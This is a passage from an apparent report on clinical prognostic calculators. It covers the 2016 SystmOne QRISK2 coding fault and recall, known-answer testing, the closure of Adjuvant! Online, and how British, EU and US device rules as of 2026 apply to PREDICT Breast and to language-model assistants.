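According to *In full*, a letter from Geddes that NHS England sent to practices in June 2016, the fault affected scores when SystmOne filled in the calculator from a patient's record, or when a practice searched its records for people at high risk. A GP who cleared the form and typed in the details got the correct score, because there were no codes to translate. The public web version was unaffected for the same reason, as it has no connection to medical records.

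### From discovery to recall

The dates below come mainly from NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017), Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016) and Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. The MHRA regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, and the HSCIC was the health service's data agency.

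| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | First affected scores |
| April 2016 | TPP identifies the mapping errors and tells the HSCIC |
| 26 April | The MHRA hears of the fault |
| 29 April | GPs receive a warning and a first list of patients |
| 11 May | The MHRA writes to practices |
| About 12 May | TPP disables the calculator on the MHRA's instructions |
| 9 June | The MHRA announces that the calculator is fixed, and TPP sends practices lists covering the whole period |
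| 16 and 29 June | The HSCIC alerts practices with other record systems to patients who have moved from a SystmOne practice |
| 28 February 2017 | A scheme to pay practices for the reviews begins |
| 31 October 2017 | Deadline for practices to declare that they have finished |

The calculator stayed on for about two weeks after GPs received the warning. GP leaders told Pulse that pop-up messages about possible inaccuracy had appeared for some months, so it may have stayed on much longer after the first signs of trouble. The MHRA said it would investigate whether the tool had stayed on too long, but its June statement, MHRA (2016), does not address this.

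Disabling the QRISK2 calculator did little harm because GPs could use the web version instead. The web version carried a smaller risk of its own because somebody had to copy each patient's details into it by hand. Ardens makes templates for GP record systems, and its help page *QRISK3 calculator* warns of human error when GPs do this with QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2.

Pulse reported that the first lists went back only to October 2015 and named around 20 patients for each GP partner. Later lists went back to 2009. NHS England's clinical directors told practices which patients to review first, based on the scores at which doctors consider treatment. NICE had recommended statins above a risk of 20 per cent until 2014, when it lowered the threshold to 10 per cent.

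| Priority | Patients | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not taking statins | Below 20% | 20% or higher, or an illness for which doctors recommend statins anyway |
| 2 | Not taking statins | Below 10% | 10–20% |
| 3 | Taking statins | 10% or higher | Below 10% |
| 4 | High blood pressure, not taking drugs for it | Below 20% | 20% or higher |

The HSCIC traced patients who had left a SystmOne practice and sent each patient's NHS number, old score and new score to their new practice.

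Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores* reports that about half of the 2,500 affected practices had not opened their lists some weeks after they were sent. NHS England then offered practices £6.50 per patient reviewed, with money from TPP. By then, according to Pulse, the estimated number of patients had risen to nearly 300,000, so the payments could have reached about £1.95 million.

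### What is known about harm

The MHRA described the overall risk to affected patients as low. TPP said that most errors were small and that GPs would need to see only a "handful" of patients whose scores had crossed a treatment threshold.

The lists are hard to reconcile with that. Nearly everyone in the four priority groups had crossed a threshold. TPP's total of 260,000 to 270,000 patients works out at about 100 per practice, the number NHS England expected each practice to review. The total therefore seems to count the people on the lists. It would leave out anyone whose score was wrong but stayed on the same side of the threshold, so the number of wrong scores was probably higher.

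However, the fault did not cause every crossing. TPP calculated the new scores from patients' latest data, and some patients were seven years older than when they got their original score. A person with a correct score of 8 per cent in 2009 could easily have reached 12 per cent by 2016 through age alone. To isolate the effect of the fault, TPP would have had to repeat each old calculation with the corrected codes and the patient's data from that date.

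Patients already taking statins were also difficult to reassess because the drug had lowered their cholesterol, so a new score below 10 per cent did not show that they had never needed it. NHS England advised GPs to explain this uncertainty and let patients choose between continuing and trying a period without the drug. Those who stopped could have their risk checked every year.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the people harmed. Each practice had to declare how many patients it had reviewed and how many needed a consultation, but NHS England does not seem to have released national totals. Even those totals would not include the heart attacks and strokes that earlier treatment could have prevented, or the side effects of unnecessary statins.

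A low risk to each patient can still add up to considerable harm. Suppose that one in twenty of the 270,000, or 13,500 people, went without a statin for three years when they should have had one. If 4.5 per cent of them had a heart attack or stroke in that time, and statins would have prevented a quarter of these, the fault led to about 150 heart attacks and strokes. The added risk for each person was only about 1 per cent. These figures are invented, and the true number could be much lower or higher.

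### A test with known answers

A simple test would probably have found the fault in 2009. The tester creates imaginary patients whose correct scores are known, runs them through each installed copy of the calculator and compares the results.

*R package “QRISK3”* (2020) describes such a test for QRISK2's successor. The developers had rewritten the formula in two other programming languages and wanted to check both copies against the original. They started with an imaginary 64-year-old who had none of the listed illnesses, then changed one risk factor at a time. The patient's risk was 17.2 per cent without atrial fibrillation and 36.0 per cent with it. If a copy had lost the code for atrial fibrillation, it would have given 17.2 per cent in both cases, and the tester would have seen which risk factor the copy had mishandled.

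To find the fault in SystmOne, the tester would have had to enter the illness as a code in an imaginary patient's record and let the system fill in the calculator. Typing the details into the form would have given the right answer, because the fault lay in how the system filled in the form from the record. One record per illness would not be enough, since GPs can record the same illness under several codes. Someone other than the people who built the calculator should list the codes to test, because a code missing from the calculator might otherwise be missing from the test too.

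In the licence for its open-source code, *QRISK2-2014*, ClinRisk warns that it cannot prevent someone from "getting the inputs wrong" and that users must check their copy against the original. Such an error is easy to make with the R package because it numbers the smoking categories differently. In the original code, 0 means a non-smoker and 1 an ex-smoker, but in the package 1 means a non-smoker. A researcher who transfers data without changing the numbers will record every ex-smoker as someone who has never smoked.

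Similar faults are common in other decision-support software. Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, cites a survey in which 93 per cent of chief medical information officers reported at least one malfunction. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases in which drug alerts failed to appear or appeared wrongly. A common cause was an error in a list of the ways to give a drug, such as by mouth or on the skin.

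Decision-support tools need retesting after installation. According to *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories*, faults often follow changes to codes or to other software, and a missing alert can go unnoticed for a long time. Software can automatically rerun tests on hundreds of imaginary patients after each change.

### What to do when a tool gives wrong answers

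The SystmOne case suggests a procedure that the operators of any prognostic tool could write down before they need it.

1. Detect faults early. Run the test patients after every change to the formula, the form or any connected system. Give users an address for reporting odd results, and make one named person responsible for reading the reports.
2. Stop the calculator if users have a correct alternative. If they have none and the fault affects only some patients, leave it running with a warning that identifies those patients and gives the direction of the error. This decision should take a day or two.
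3. Trace the people affected. Keep each original result and compare it with a corrected one based on the same data, so that ageing and treatment do not obscure the size of the error.
4. Correct the fault and ask someone outside the team to check it. TPP made its new mappings with the HSCIC and the MHRA, and it said the calculator went through external validation before GPs could use it again (Pulse).
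5. Tell clinicians and patients, starting with those whose treatment may need to change. Check whether clinicians have opened the message, and contact those who have not.
6. Report the fault to the regulators in each country where the law requires it.
7. Test every other copy, and any other tool that uses the same data. After the SystmOne fault, the MHRA investigated whether other calculators in the system had the same problem. For PREDICT Breast, this step would cover the old website, each translation and every licensed app.

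### Finding people who used an anonymous website

TPP could list the affected patients because SystmOne held their names, diagnoses and old scores. The HSCIC could then use NHS numbers to find people who had moved. PREDICT's operators have no comparable records. On the sister site for prostate cancer, information that users enter "never leaves your local machine", according to Predict Prostate's *Site Privacy*, and the operators collect only anonymous traffic statistics. The breast cancer site has the same design and probably works the same way. If so, its operators cannot see what users enter and would have to change the site before they could monitor entries for sudden shifts.

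When the developers corrected the baseline in version 3.1, they had no way to list the women who had seen version 3.0's lower estimates of benefit.

A fault in PREDICT also leaves less time to act. A GP can prescribe a statin several years late and still prevent some heart attacks. Chemotherapy usually starts within weeks of surgery, and a woman cannot undo an unnecessary course, so a warning that took two months to reach her oncologist would often come too late.

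If the operators collected users' names and patients' details, they would hold sensitive medical data from some 200 countries, each with its own privacy laws. It would be safer for hospitals to keep the record, as they could for monitoring. The results page could give the date, the version number and everything the doctor entered as a line of text to paste into the patient's notes. If the operators later found that version 3.1 had miscalculated the benefit for HER2-positive tumours during March, each hospital could search its own files for the women affected.

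Many hospitals would not do this, and some still keep paper notes. The operators should therefore also offer doctors an optional mailing list and keep current contacts for licensees, guideline bodies and cancer societies. Patients who use the site on their own would see a notice only if they returned to it.

### The end of Adjuvant! Online

A tool can also fail by becoming inaccessible. Adjuvant! Online, which estimated the benefit of treatment after breast cancer surgery, had been unavailable since the end of 2015, according to *Communicating prognosis to women with early breast cancer*, a 2019 review. *Internet tools to enhance breast cancer care*, published in April 2016, still called it probably the most widely used tool of its kind and gave its web address.

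The only documented reason, given in that review, is that the site was "shut down for updates". The review's search for new publications continued until January 2019 but found no information about a relaunch. It is not known whether money, outdated data or something else kept the site offline.

Doctors could use PREDICT instead, but unlike Adjuvant! Online, it did not take other illnesses into account or estimate the risk that the cancer would return. The loss was limited, however, because Adjuvant! Online could be unreliable, as a Dutch test of women aged 65 and over had already shown. It overestimated ten-year survival by 9.8 percentage points when the researchers entered every woman's health as average for her age, and underestimated it by 17.1 points when they used an expert panel's definition of other illnesses.

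Doctors who lose a tool without replacing it must rely on their own judgement. Pharoah, PREDICT's developer, told the University of Cambridge that doctors tend to overestimate risk because they remember the patients whose cancer returned and forget those who stayed well. If he is right, some women would have chemotherapy they did not need. Nobody appears to have measured what happened after Adjuvant! Online closed.

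American doctors and patients can now also use *ASSESS*, which the breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen built with two US cancer centres. The charity describes it as similar to "the former Adjuvant! Online tool", but it estimates survival for five years, whereas Adjuvant! Online gave ten-year figures.

Some tools stay online without anyone maintaining them. The 2019 review noted that a third breast cancer calculator, CancerMath, did not seem to be receiving updates. Leaving a tool online in this state can be worse than closing it, because doctors get no sign that its predictions are becoming outdated.

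### What PREDICT needs to keep running

PREDICT has so far kept running on little money. A committee turned down Pharoah's application for funds to improve it, and in 2021 the University of Cambridge wrote that PREDICT still needed secure long-term funding. Anglia Ruskin University described the work on version 3.0 as "largely unfunded".

The people and organisations behind the tool have also changed. Pharoah has left the Cambridge post he held when he launched it. The Winton Centre, which built the present interface, was a fixed-term project and closed at the end of 2022. Some of its staff stayed on to hand over their work with the health service, and the last of that work was due to finish in December 2024. Public Health England, which hosted the website, no longer exists.

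**Funding.** Research grants usually pay for new work over a fixed period, but a public tool needs someone to test it, answer users and correct faults every year. Health services that tell doctors to use PREDICT could share this cost. If a maintainer costs £100,000 a year, the £1.95 million set against the SystmOne fault would pay for one for almost 20 years. A tool that estimates the benefit of drugs should not depend on funding from the companies that sell them, but according to the 2019 review, the pharmaceutical industry partly finances PREDICT.

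At least one person besides Pharoah, preferably at another institution, should be able to run the service. The team could check this once a year by asking that person to rebuild the site from the stored code and reproduce the correct results for a set of test patients.

If the operators publish the code, others can find errors in it and keep the tool running if the original team stops. But publishing also leads to more copies, any of which may contain a fault like the one in SystmOne. The operators should publish test patients with each version, as the developers of the QRISK3 package did, and ask anyone who installs a copy to report the results.

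The operators of the PREDICT calculator should have a plan for closing it. What Works Wellbeing, a British research centre, announced in December 2023 that it would close at the end of April 2024. Its *Statement of closure* (2023) is still online, on a website with a notice that it will not be updated. Leaving a website up without updates works for reports but would be dangerous for a calculator, whose predictions become too pessimistic as survival improves. PREDICT's operators should give at least six months' notice, recommend a replacement that researchers have tested in the countries concerned, and switch off the calculator on the closing date. The code and test patients should stay in a public archive.

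## Meeting regulatory duties in several jurisdictions

Doctors can open PREDICT Breast's website in any country, so its operators may have legal duties wherever doctors use it. For each country, they need to know whether the law treats the tool as a medical device, who counts as its manufacturer, what risk class it falls into, what they must report after release and which updates need approval. The table shows how the rules probably apply in December 2026 if the intended users are doctors.

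| | Great Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a device? | Probably | Almost certainly | Perhaps, but the regulator does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Risk class | I, the lowest | IIa or higher | Not applicable |
| Who checks it before release | The manufacturer | An independent body | Nobody |
| Routine safety report | Every three years | Every one or two years | None |
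| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 10 or 15 days | None |

### Device status in Britain and the EU

In both the EU and Britain, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR) includes prediction and prognosis among those purposes, so it covers a tool that estimates an individual patient's survival. Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 have an older definition that covers diagnosis, monitoring and treatment but does not mention prognosis. PREDICT probably meets this definition anyway, because it estimates what each treatment would achieve. The MHRA, the British regulator, had the QRISK2 heart disease calculator switched off in 2016, which suggests that it regards such calculators as devices.

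Developers in Britain must determine whether their product is a medical device. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, which advises developers of health technology, lists this as a legal requirement.

It is unclear whether PREDICT Breast is registered as a medical device. A web search turns up no statement of its status, but that is weak evidence that it is unregistered. A hospital that relies on the tool should check the MHRA's public register of devices. It should also check for a UKCA or CE mark, which a registered device should carry as the manufacturer's declaration that it meets British or EU requirements.

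NICE does not license devices, so its recommendation of PREDICT Breast does not determine the tool's legal status. However, a university submission to the REF, the UK's national research assessment, describes the tool as "approved for clinical decision-making" by NICE.

### The American test of independent review

In 2016 the US Congress excluded decision-support software that meets four criteria from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and is not legally binding. The table applies the criteria to PREDICT and to an assistant built on a language model, such as OpenEvidence.

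| Criterion | PREDICT Breast | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not analyse medical images or signals | Meets it, because the doctor types in the tumour's size and grade | Fails if it interprets a scan or a heart tracing |
| 2. Works from medical information | Meets it | Depends on the sources behind each answer |
| 3. Supports a health professional's decision without directing it | Probably meets it, or falls under the FDA's exemption for single outputs | May fail if it names one treatment when several are reasonable |
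| 4. Lets the professional independently review the basis of the recommendation | Can meet it with good documentation | Hard to meet |

Risk calculators used to have difficulty meeting the third criterion, because the FDA's 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device function. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had argued that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions Congress had not set.

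The FDA now exercises "enforcement discretion" over software that gives a single output, if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements. One of the FDA's examples, which is similar to PREDICT, is a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help doctors and patients plan. At a public briefing in March, an FDA official confirmed that the policy covers a single risk score where one is clinically appropriate (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

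To meet the fourth criterion, a doctor must be able to understand where a recommendation comes from and rely mainly on their own judgement. The FDA recommends that developers give doctors the following:

- the tool's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the information it needs, and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation, including patient groups in which its accuracy is untested or varies widely
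- any missing or unexpected values for the patient in question

Doctors need time to review the basis for a tool's recommendation. The FDA therefore regards a tool that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours as a device, while one that predicts heart disease over a longer period may not face enforcement. People tend to trust automated suggestions too much (automation bias), and urgency makes this tendency worse.

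PREDICT, a survival calculator, is well placed to meet the fourth criterion. A woman and her oncologist usually have days or weeks to decide. The developers have published the model's weights, so a statistician could recalculate a prediction by hand, and an oncologist can see which characteristics raise or lower the risk. To follow the recommendations fully, the operators would also have to tell doctors about the tool's poor calibration in older women and its errors in Black and Asian American women.

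However, the exclusion covers only software for health professionals. The FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients or carers as a device, although it may choose not to enforce its device rules for low-risk products. Patients already use PREDICT on their own. If its operators encouraged this in the United States, they would weaken their claim that the exclusion covers it.

At the briefing, the FDA said that a language-model assistant may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its recommendations. Links to journal articles help, but the doctor also needs to know why the assistant chose those articles and whether it left out others with conflicting findings. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It is a device because users cannot read the full study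 reports or see which studies best match the patient.

An assistant would have a similar problem if it cited articles behind a paywall. Its developer would also struggle to describe the training data well enough for a doctor to judge whether the data represent the patient. A doctor may ask about a cholesterol drug, which leaves time for review, and next about a suspected stroke, which does not. A developer could exclude urgent questions from the stated purpose, but would need a way to stop doctors asking them.

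The fourth criterion concerns transparency, not accuracy, so a fully documented calculator could meet it and still greatly overestimate survival in older women. An oncologist who reads the documentation can notice that the model leaves out other illnesses, but cannot work out the size of the resulting error without data on thousands of patients.

The first criterion also separates tools by the data they use, even when they affect the same decision. ArteraAI Breast, a commercial product that analyses images of tumour tissue to guide treatment, needed FDA clearance. According to Medical Device Network, it received clearance after obtaining a European CE mark. PREDICT uses a pathologist's description of the tumour and can avoid FDA review, though an error in either tool could lead a woman to have the wrong treatment.

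### Who counts as the manufacturer

In EU law, the manufacturer is the person or organisation that makes a device, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. PREDICT's manufacturer could be hard to identify, because several organisations built and hosted it and two of them no longer exist. A company that puts the algorithm into an app under its own brand is probably the manufacturer of that app, with its own duties.

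The MDR applies to devices supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the user pays, and to devices offered to people in the EU through a website. A university could argue that a free research tool is not commercial, but PREDICT's licence fees weaken that argument.

Manufacturers outside the EU, which now include British universities, must appoint a representative there. Foreign manufacturers need an equivalent "responsible person" in the UK. A company with a sales office in each region can manage this, but a small academic team would have to find and pay a representative.

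Hospitals that make software for their own patients have lighter regulatory duties. The MHRA's guidance on Britain's new surveillance rules (2025) exempts devices that healthcare establishments make in-house. The EU has a similar exemption, with conditions. Neither exemption would cover a calculator that a hospital makes available worldwide.

### Which class the tool belongs to

A device's class determines who must check it. In the lowest class, the manufacturer declares that the device meets the requirements. Devices in higher classes need a certificate from an independent organisation, known as a notified body in EU law and an approved body in British law.

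Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Read literally, the rule could put PREDICT in class III, since a woman who forgoes chemotherapy because of a wrong prediction may die.

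EU guidance softens the rule by making the class also depend on how much the information influences the decision. For a life-threatening disease, software is in class IIa if it only informs the decision, IIb if it drives the decision, and III if it determines diagnosis or treatment by itself. PREDICT's designers mean it to inform a discussion, which suggests class IIa. A hospital that strictly follows the 3-point and 5-point thresholds comes closer to letting the tool drive the decision, but this would not change the class, because the class depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose.

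In Britain, the older rules put most software of this kind in class I. Patient Safety Learning (2026), a website summarising a *Health Service Journal* article, gives the example of a chatbot to treat severe mental illness. The chatbot would be in the same class as a walking stick, and its maker could self-certify its safety, while software to diagnose the illness would face more scrutiny.

The same website can therefore be in class I in Great Britain and class IIa in the EU. It also falls under two regimes within the United Kingdom, because Northern Ireland follows the EU's surveillance rules, according to the MHRA's *Medical devices*. Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices. The government consulted in early 2026 on accepting them indefinitely, according to the UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). That memorandum concerns an EU proposal to amend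 the MDR, so the EU classes may change too.

British rules are also changing. The MHRA published draft regulations on 8 May 2026, and Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) gives December as the expected adoption date. Lawyers and consultants disagree about whether the draft changes the requirements for software. Hill's *MHRA publishes draft statutory instrument* (2026) lists software among the areas with stronger requirements, while the law firm DAC Beachcroft writes that the software provisions have not changed, presumably because the MHRA was waiting for a national commission on AI in healthcare.

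That commission reported in September, and in October the government accepted all 44 of its recommendations, though this does not itself change the law (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). Ministers have also proposed amendments to the Health Bill that would support a future licensing regime for devices (Healthcare Today, 2026, *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled*). Until new rules take effect, an operator should plan for class I in Great Britain but expect a higher class later.

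### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets extra duties for "high-risk" systems, including managing risks, checking the quality of training data, keeping logs, enabling human oversight and monitoring the system after release. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment, which broadly means class IIa and above.

A language-model assistant is clearly an AI system under the Act, but PREDICT might not be. The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, and a Cox model produces predictions. But European Commission guidelines exclude simple statistical prediction, and Anglia Ruskin University describes PREDICT as a product of traditional statistics. PREDICT's operators would need legal advice.

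The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those that product safety law also covers. Medical devices are in the second group, whose duties were originally due to start in August 2027.

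The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which will take some AI systems out of the high-risk category, but not a prognostic tool that is a device in its own right. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* notes that the provisional agreement exempted machinery, but not medical devices, from direct application of the AI Act. Device manufacturers will probably have to comply with both the AI Act and device law. The Commission can remove particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection, so the overlap may shrink before 2028.

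### What operators must report after release

On 16 June 2025, Britain strengthened its rules on post-market surveillance, the manufacturer's duty to collect and act on safety and performance data. *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2024) require every manufacturer to have a written surveillance plan. The plan must cover how the manufacturer will collect complaints and user feedback, which indicators and thresholds would prompt it to reassess the risks, and which statistical method it will use to detect a significant increase in incidents. If the regulator requests the plan, the manufacturer must provide it within three working days.

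The plan must also specify the device's lifetime. The MHRA's examples are an implant, a scanner, a wheelchair and a laboratory analyser, but not a website such as PREDICT. PREDICT's operators could define each version's lifetime as the period for which they expect its predictions to stay accurate. Each version would then have an expiry date, which the old version 2.2 site lacks.

Manufacturers of class I devices must write a surveillance report within three years of release and update it at least every three years. The interval is two years for class IIa and one year for higher classes. Reports for these higher classes must also estimate how many people use the device inside and outside the UK and, where practicable, how often. PREDICT's operators do not have reliable figures for this, but the counting method described earlier would supply them.

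A **serious incident** is one that led, or might lead, to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. The manufacturer must report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration, and 2 days for a serious public health threat. The EU has the same deadlines.

These reporting rules are easier to apply to a broken implant than to a wrong probability. Suppose an error in PREDICT's baseline led 1,000 women to decline chemotherapy that would have raised their ten-year survival by 3 percentage points. About 30 more of them would die within ten years, but nobody could tell which deaths the error had caused. Because the error "might lead to" deaths, it seems to qualify as a serious incident even if nobody complains. If the regulator decided that the error threatened a significant number of people and needed prompt action,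 the operators would have two days to report it.

Poor calibration in one country is less clearly an incident, because the software calculates as its developers intended. However, the definition of an incident includes worsening performance, inadequate design and inadequate information for users, so an unexplained overestimate in older women could qualify. The operators could reduce the uncertainty by setting a threshold in the plan. For example, they might assess whether an incident has occurred whenever a national registry study finds an O/E ratio below 0.8 or above 1.2.

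Before a manufacturer acts to prevent serious incidents with a device already in use, it must normally assess the risks of the action and send the regulator an initial report and a draft safety notice. In an emergency, it can act first and report afterwards. A change like the one from version 3.0 to 3.1 might now fall under these rules. The manufacturer must also take all reasonable steps to send the notice to users, which is hard when the device is a website with anonymous users.

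Manufacturers must also tell the British regulator when they take such action only abroad. If PREDICT's operators added a safety warning for older Dutch women but not for British ones, they might have to explain why.

The operators must keep their surveillance documents for at least ten years. They should keep them longer, because ten years is barely enough time to learn whether a ten-year survival prediction was right.

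### When an update needs fresh approval

In Great Britain, the manufacturer of a class I calculator can change the model without anyone's permission, as long as it updates its technical documents and confirms that the new version still meets the requirements. In the EU, the manufacturer of a class IIa device must tell its notified body about substantial changes and wait for approval. A refit such as version 3.0, with new predictors and a new baseline, would almost certainly count as substantial.

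In 2022, Feng and colleagues wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required algorithms in AI devices to stay "locked", or unchanged, after approval. Locking prevents harmful updates but also stops developers from correcting drift. At the end of that year, Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers get advance approval for defined future updates. Under FDA guidance, a plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

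If PREDICT ever needed FDA clearance, a plan could allow its developers to do the following each year:

1. Estimate a new multiplier for the baseline hazard from at least 400 recent deaths.
2. Accept it only if it lies between 0.8 and 1.25.
3. Test the result on patients from another registry, and require an O/E ratio between 0.9 and 1.1 overall and no loss of accuracy in women over 70.
4. Release the new version with its number and test results on the website.

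These limits are illustrative. Adding a new predictor, or extending the tool to men, would fall outside the plan and need a new application. The plan would also commit the developers to specific tests in advance, making it harder to release an update that only seems better. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, the manufacturer of a system that continues to learn after release does not need a new assessment for changes that the original one covered.

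Some transitional rules give operators an incentive not to update their software. Under the MDR, certain software that was in class I under the previous EU rules can stay on the market without a notified body's certificate until the end of 2028, provided its design does not change significantly. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market before its duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the 2026 amendment clarified which systems qualify for this exemption.

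The purpose is to spare manufacturers from redoing old paperwork. But an old prognostic model can be more dangerous than an updated one. Version 2.2 predicted far too many breast cancer deaths in England, and a team that wanted to avoid certification would have had a reason to keep it instead of updating it.

### Many regulators and no worldwide view

Most of PREDICT's use is outside the UK, but no regulator oversees all of it. The British regulator could ask PREDICT's operators for their surveillance plan. The EU's national authorities would receive reports of serious incidents in the EU, and the FDA would probably receive nothing. If a Japanese hospital found that the tool predicted far too many deaths, these regulators might learn of it only through a journal, if at all.

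Only the manufacturer has a duty to combine the evidence from every country where a device is used. The MHRA expects manufacturers to collect data on a device's performance "across all markets", as well as public safety information about similar products. This is demanding for a small team. The British regulations do not require the manufacturer to publish its report, but if PREDICT's operators published one with calibration results by country and patient group, every regulator and hospital could use it.

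International organisations provide shared methods but don't supervise products. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, has a framework that sorts software into four risk categories, from I (lowest) to IV (highest), according to the seriousness of the illness and the influence of the software's output. For a critical illness, PREDICT would be in category II if it informs treatment and in category III if it drives treatment. The EU guidance on Rule 11 builds on this framework.

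The forum also published a guide to clinical evaluation, under which manufacturers have to show that the software's output is relevant to the disease, that the software calculates it correctly, and that it works for the intended patients. The FDA withdrew its own edition on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). But the agency's decision-support guidance of 29 January still lists the guide as an existing policy and links to the forum's website, so developers can't easily tell how much weight it has in the United States.

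The World Health Organization issued non-binding advice on regulating AI for health in 2023, covering documentation, risk management, validation and data quality. The advice is most useful in countries without an experienced device regulator, where often nobody has tested PREDICT either. The organisation does not approve calculators or track their accuracy.

### Whether stricter duties would close free tools

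People who want stricter rules can point out that a single error can affect many patients. Self-certification lets developers judge the safety of their own tools, and they may overlook a weakness or consider it unimportant. PREDICT's developers released version 3.0 knowing that it underestimated deaths from other causes. An independent assessor might have required them to correct this or warn doctors.

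Others worry that certification would end free academic tools. Developers would need a quality management system, technical files, a notified body and representatives abroad, and much of the cost of these recurs every year. A company can recover that cost from customers, but PREDICT's team has little money. If the site closed, doctors might rely on their own judgement, an old copy of the formula or a general chatbot, any of which could be less accurate.

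The FDA has moved towards lighter rules. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes the FDA commissioner's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" and notes that the agency revised its guidance without seeking public comment. Nobody has documented that regulation caused Adjuvant! Online to close, so its closure does not help settle the dispute over regulation.

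Compliance may cost little relative to how much the tool is used. If it cost a hypothetical £100,000 a year and people used the tool 30,000 times a month, the cost would be about 28 pence per use. But users don't pay for the tool. Health services that recommend it could cover the cost, and regulators could reduce it by accepting one another's assessments. The draft British regulations already include a route for relying on foreign approvals, according to Morgan Lewis.

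Surveillance after release would probably protect patients more than certification beforehand. An assessor who examined version 3.1 before release could not have measured its error in the Netherlands without Dutch data, but mandatory testing there within a year would have revealed it. For a published formula with a non-urgent use, regulators could keep the initial check light and require national calibration studies, a public report and a contact for faults. The case for treating a language-model assistant this way is weaker, because outsiders cannot inspect its reasoning as they can inspect a formula, and its developer can usually afford an independent assessment.

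## Settling who answers for the tool

Device law places most duties on the manufacturer, but several other parties influence what a patient hears. Suppose an oncologist in Utrecht tells a 78-year-old woman that, according to PREDICT Breast, 60 in 100 women like her will be alive in ten years, when the true number is 47. The developers left other illnesses out of the model because the English registry did not record them. A guideline recommended the tool, the hospital kept no list of the websites its doctors consult, and the oncologist entered every detail correctly, so each party could blame another for the error.

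A fair division makes each party responsible for what it controls and can find out.

| Party | What it controls | What it can know | What it can answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The formula and the data behind it | Accuracy in every dataset they can obtain | Correcting errors and publishing known weaknesses |
| Website host | The form, the results page and the version on display | Traffic and software faults, but not patients' outcomes | Running the formula correctly and removing old versions |
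| Makers of embedded copies | Their own copy and its link to medical records | Whether the copy matches the original | Testing the copy and passing on corrections |
| Guideline bodies | Whether to recommend the tool, and for whom | Published evidence | Keeping the recommendation in line with the current version |
| Hospitals | Which tools staff use, and what they record | Their own patients' entries and outcomes | Keeping records and acting on warnings |
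| Clinicians | What they enter and what they advise | The patient's health and wishes | Choosing suitable patients and explaining the result |
| Regulators | Whether the tool may stay in use | Incident reports from their own territory | Following up those reports |

*Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (Spiegelhalter, 2018), a conference talk, gives an example of divided responsibility. Spiegelhalter's team adapted an existing heart disease model into an online "heart age" calculator, which 2.9 million people used in three days. Many were annoyed that it gave nearly everyone a heart age above their real age and did not ask about exercise. The model was based on the records of 2.3 million people, and GPs' databases did not include physical fitness. The team had to answer the complaints, although the gap was in the records.

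### Whether the clinician is responsible

A common view is that clinicians are responsible for the decision because they make it, and this is partly right. An oncologist can see that a patient has heart failure, that her cancer has already spread, or that someone has typed 2 millimetres instead of 20. In the University of Oxford podcast interview *Communicating the evidence with Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter*, Spiegelhalter says that hospital teams treat PREDICT as "an expert in the corner". They may decide that a patient's risk is somewhat higher or lower than its figure because they know things about her that the form does not cover.

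But a clinician cannot notice that the figure is wrong on average. Wolbink and colleagues found that version 3.1 overestimated five-year survival in Dutch women of 70 and over by 7.2 percentage points. An oncologist who treats 30 such women a year would expect five or six of them to die within five years, but seven or eight would, a difference that looks like chance. The monitoring method used earlier requires about 72 deaths, or 280 patients, to detect this error. The oncologist would need more than nine years to treat that many and another five to follow the last of them, and would have to record every prediction.

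Adjusting the figure for an individual patient does not solve the problem, because the starting figure is already too high. Some users also have no clinician with them. Spiegelhalter says in the interview that his team ruled out separate versions for patients and professionals, so a woman at home sees the same page as her oncologist.

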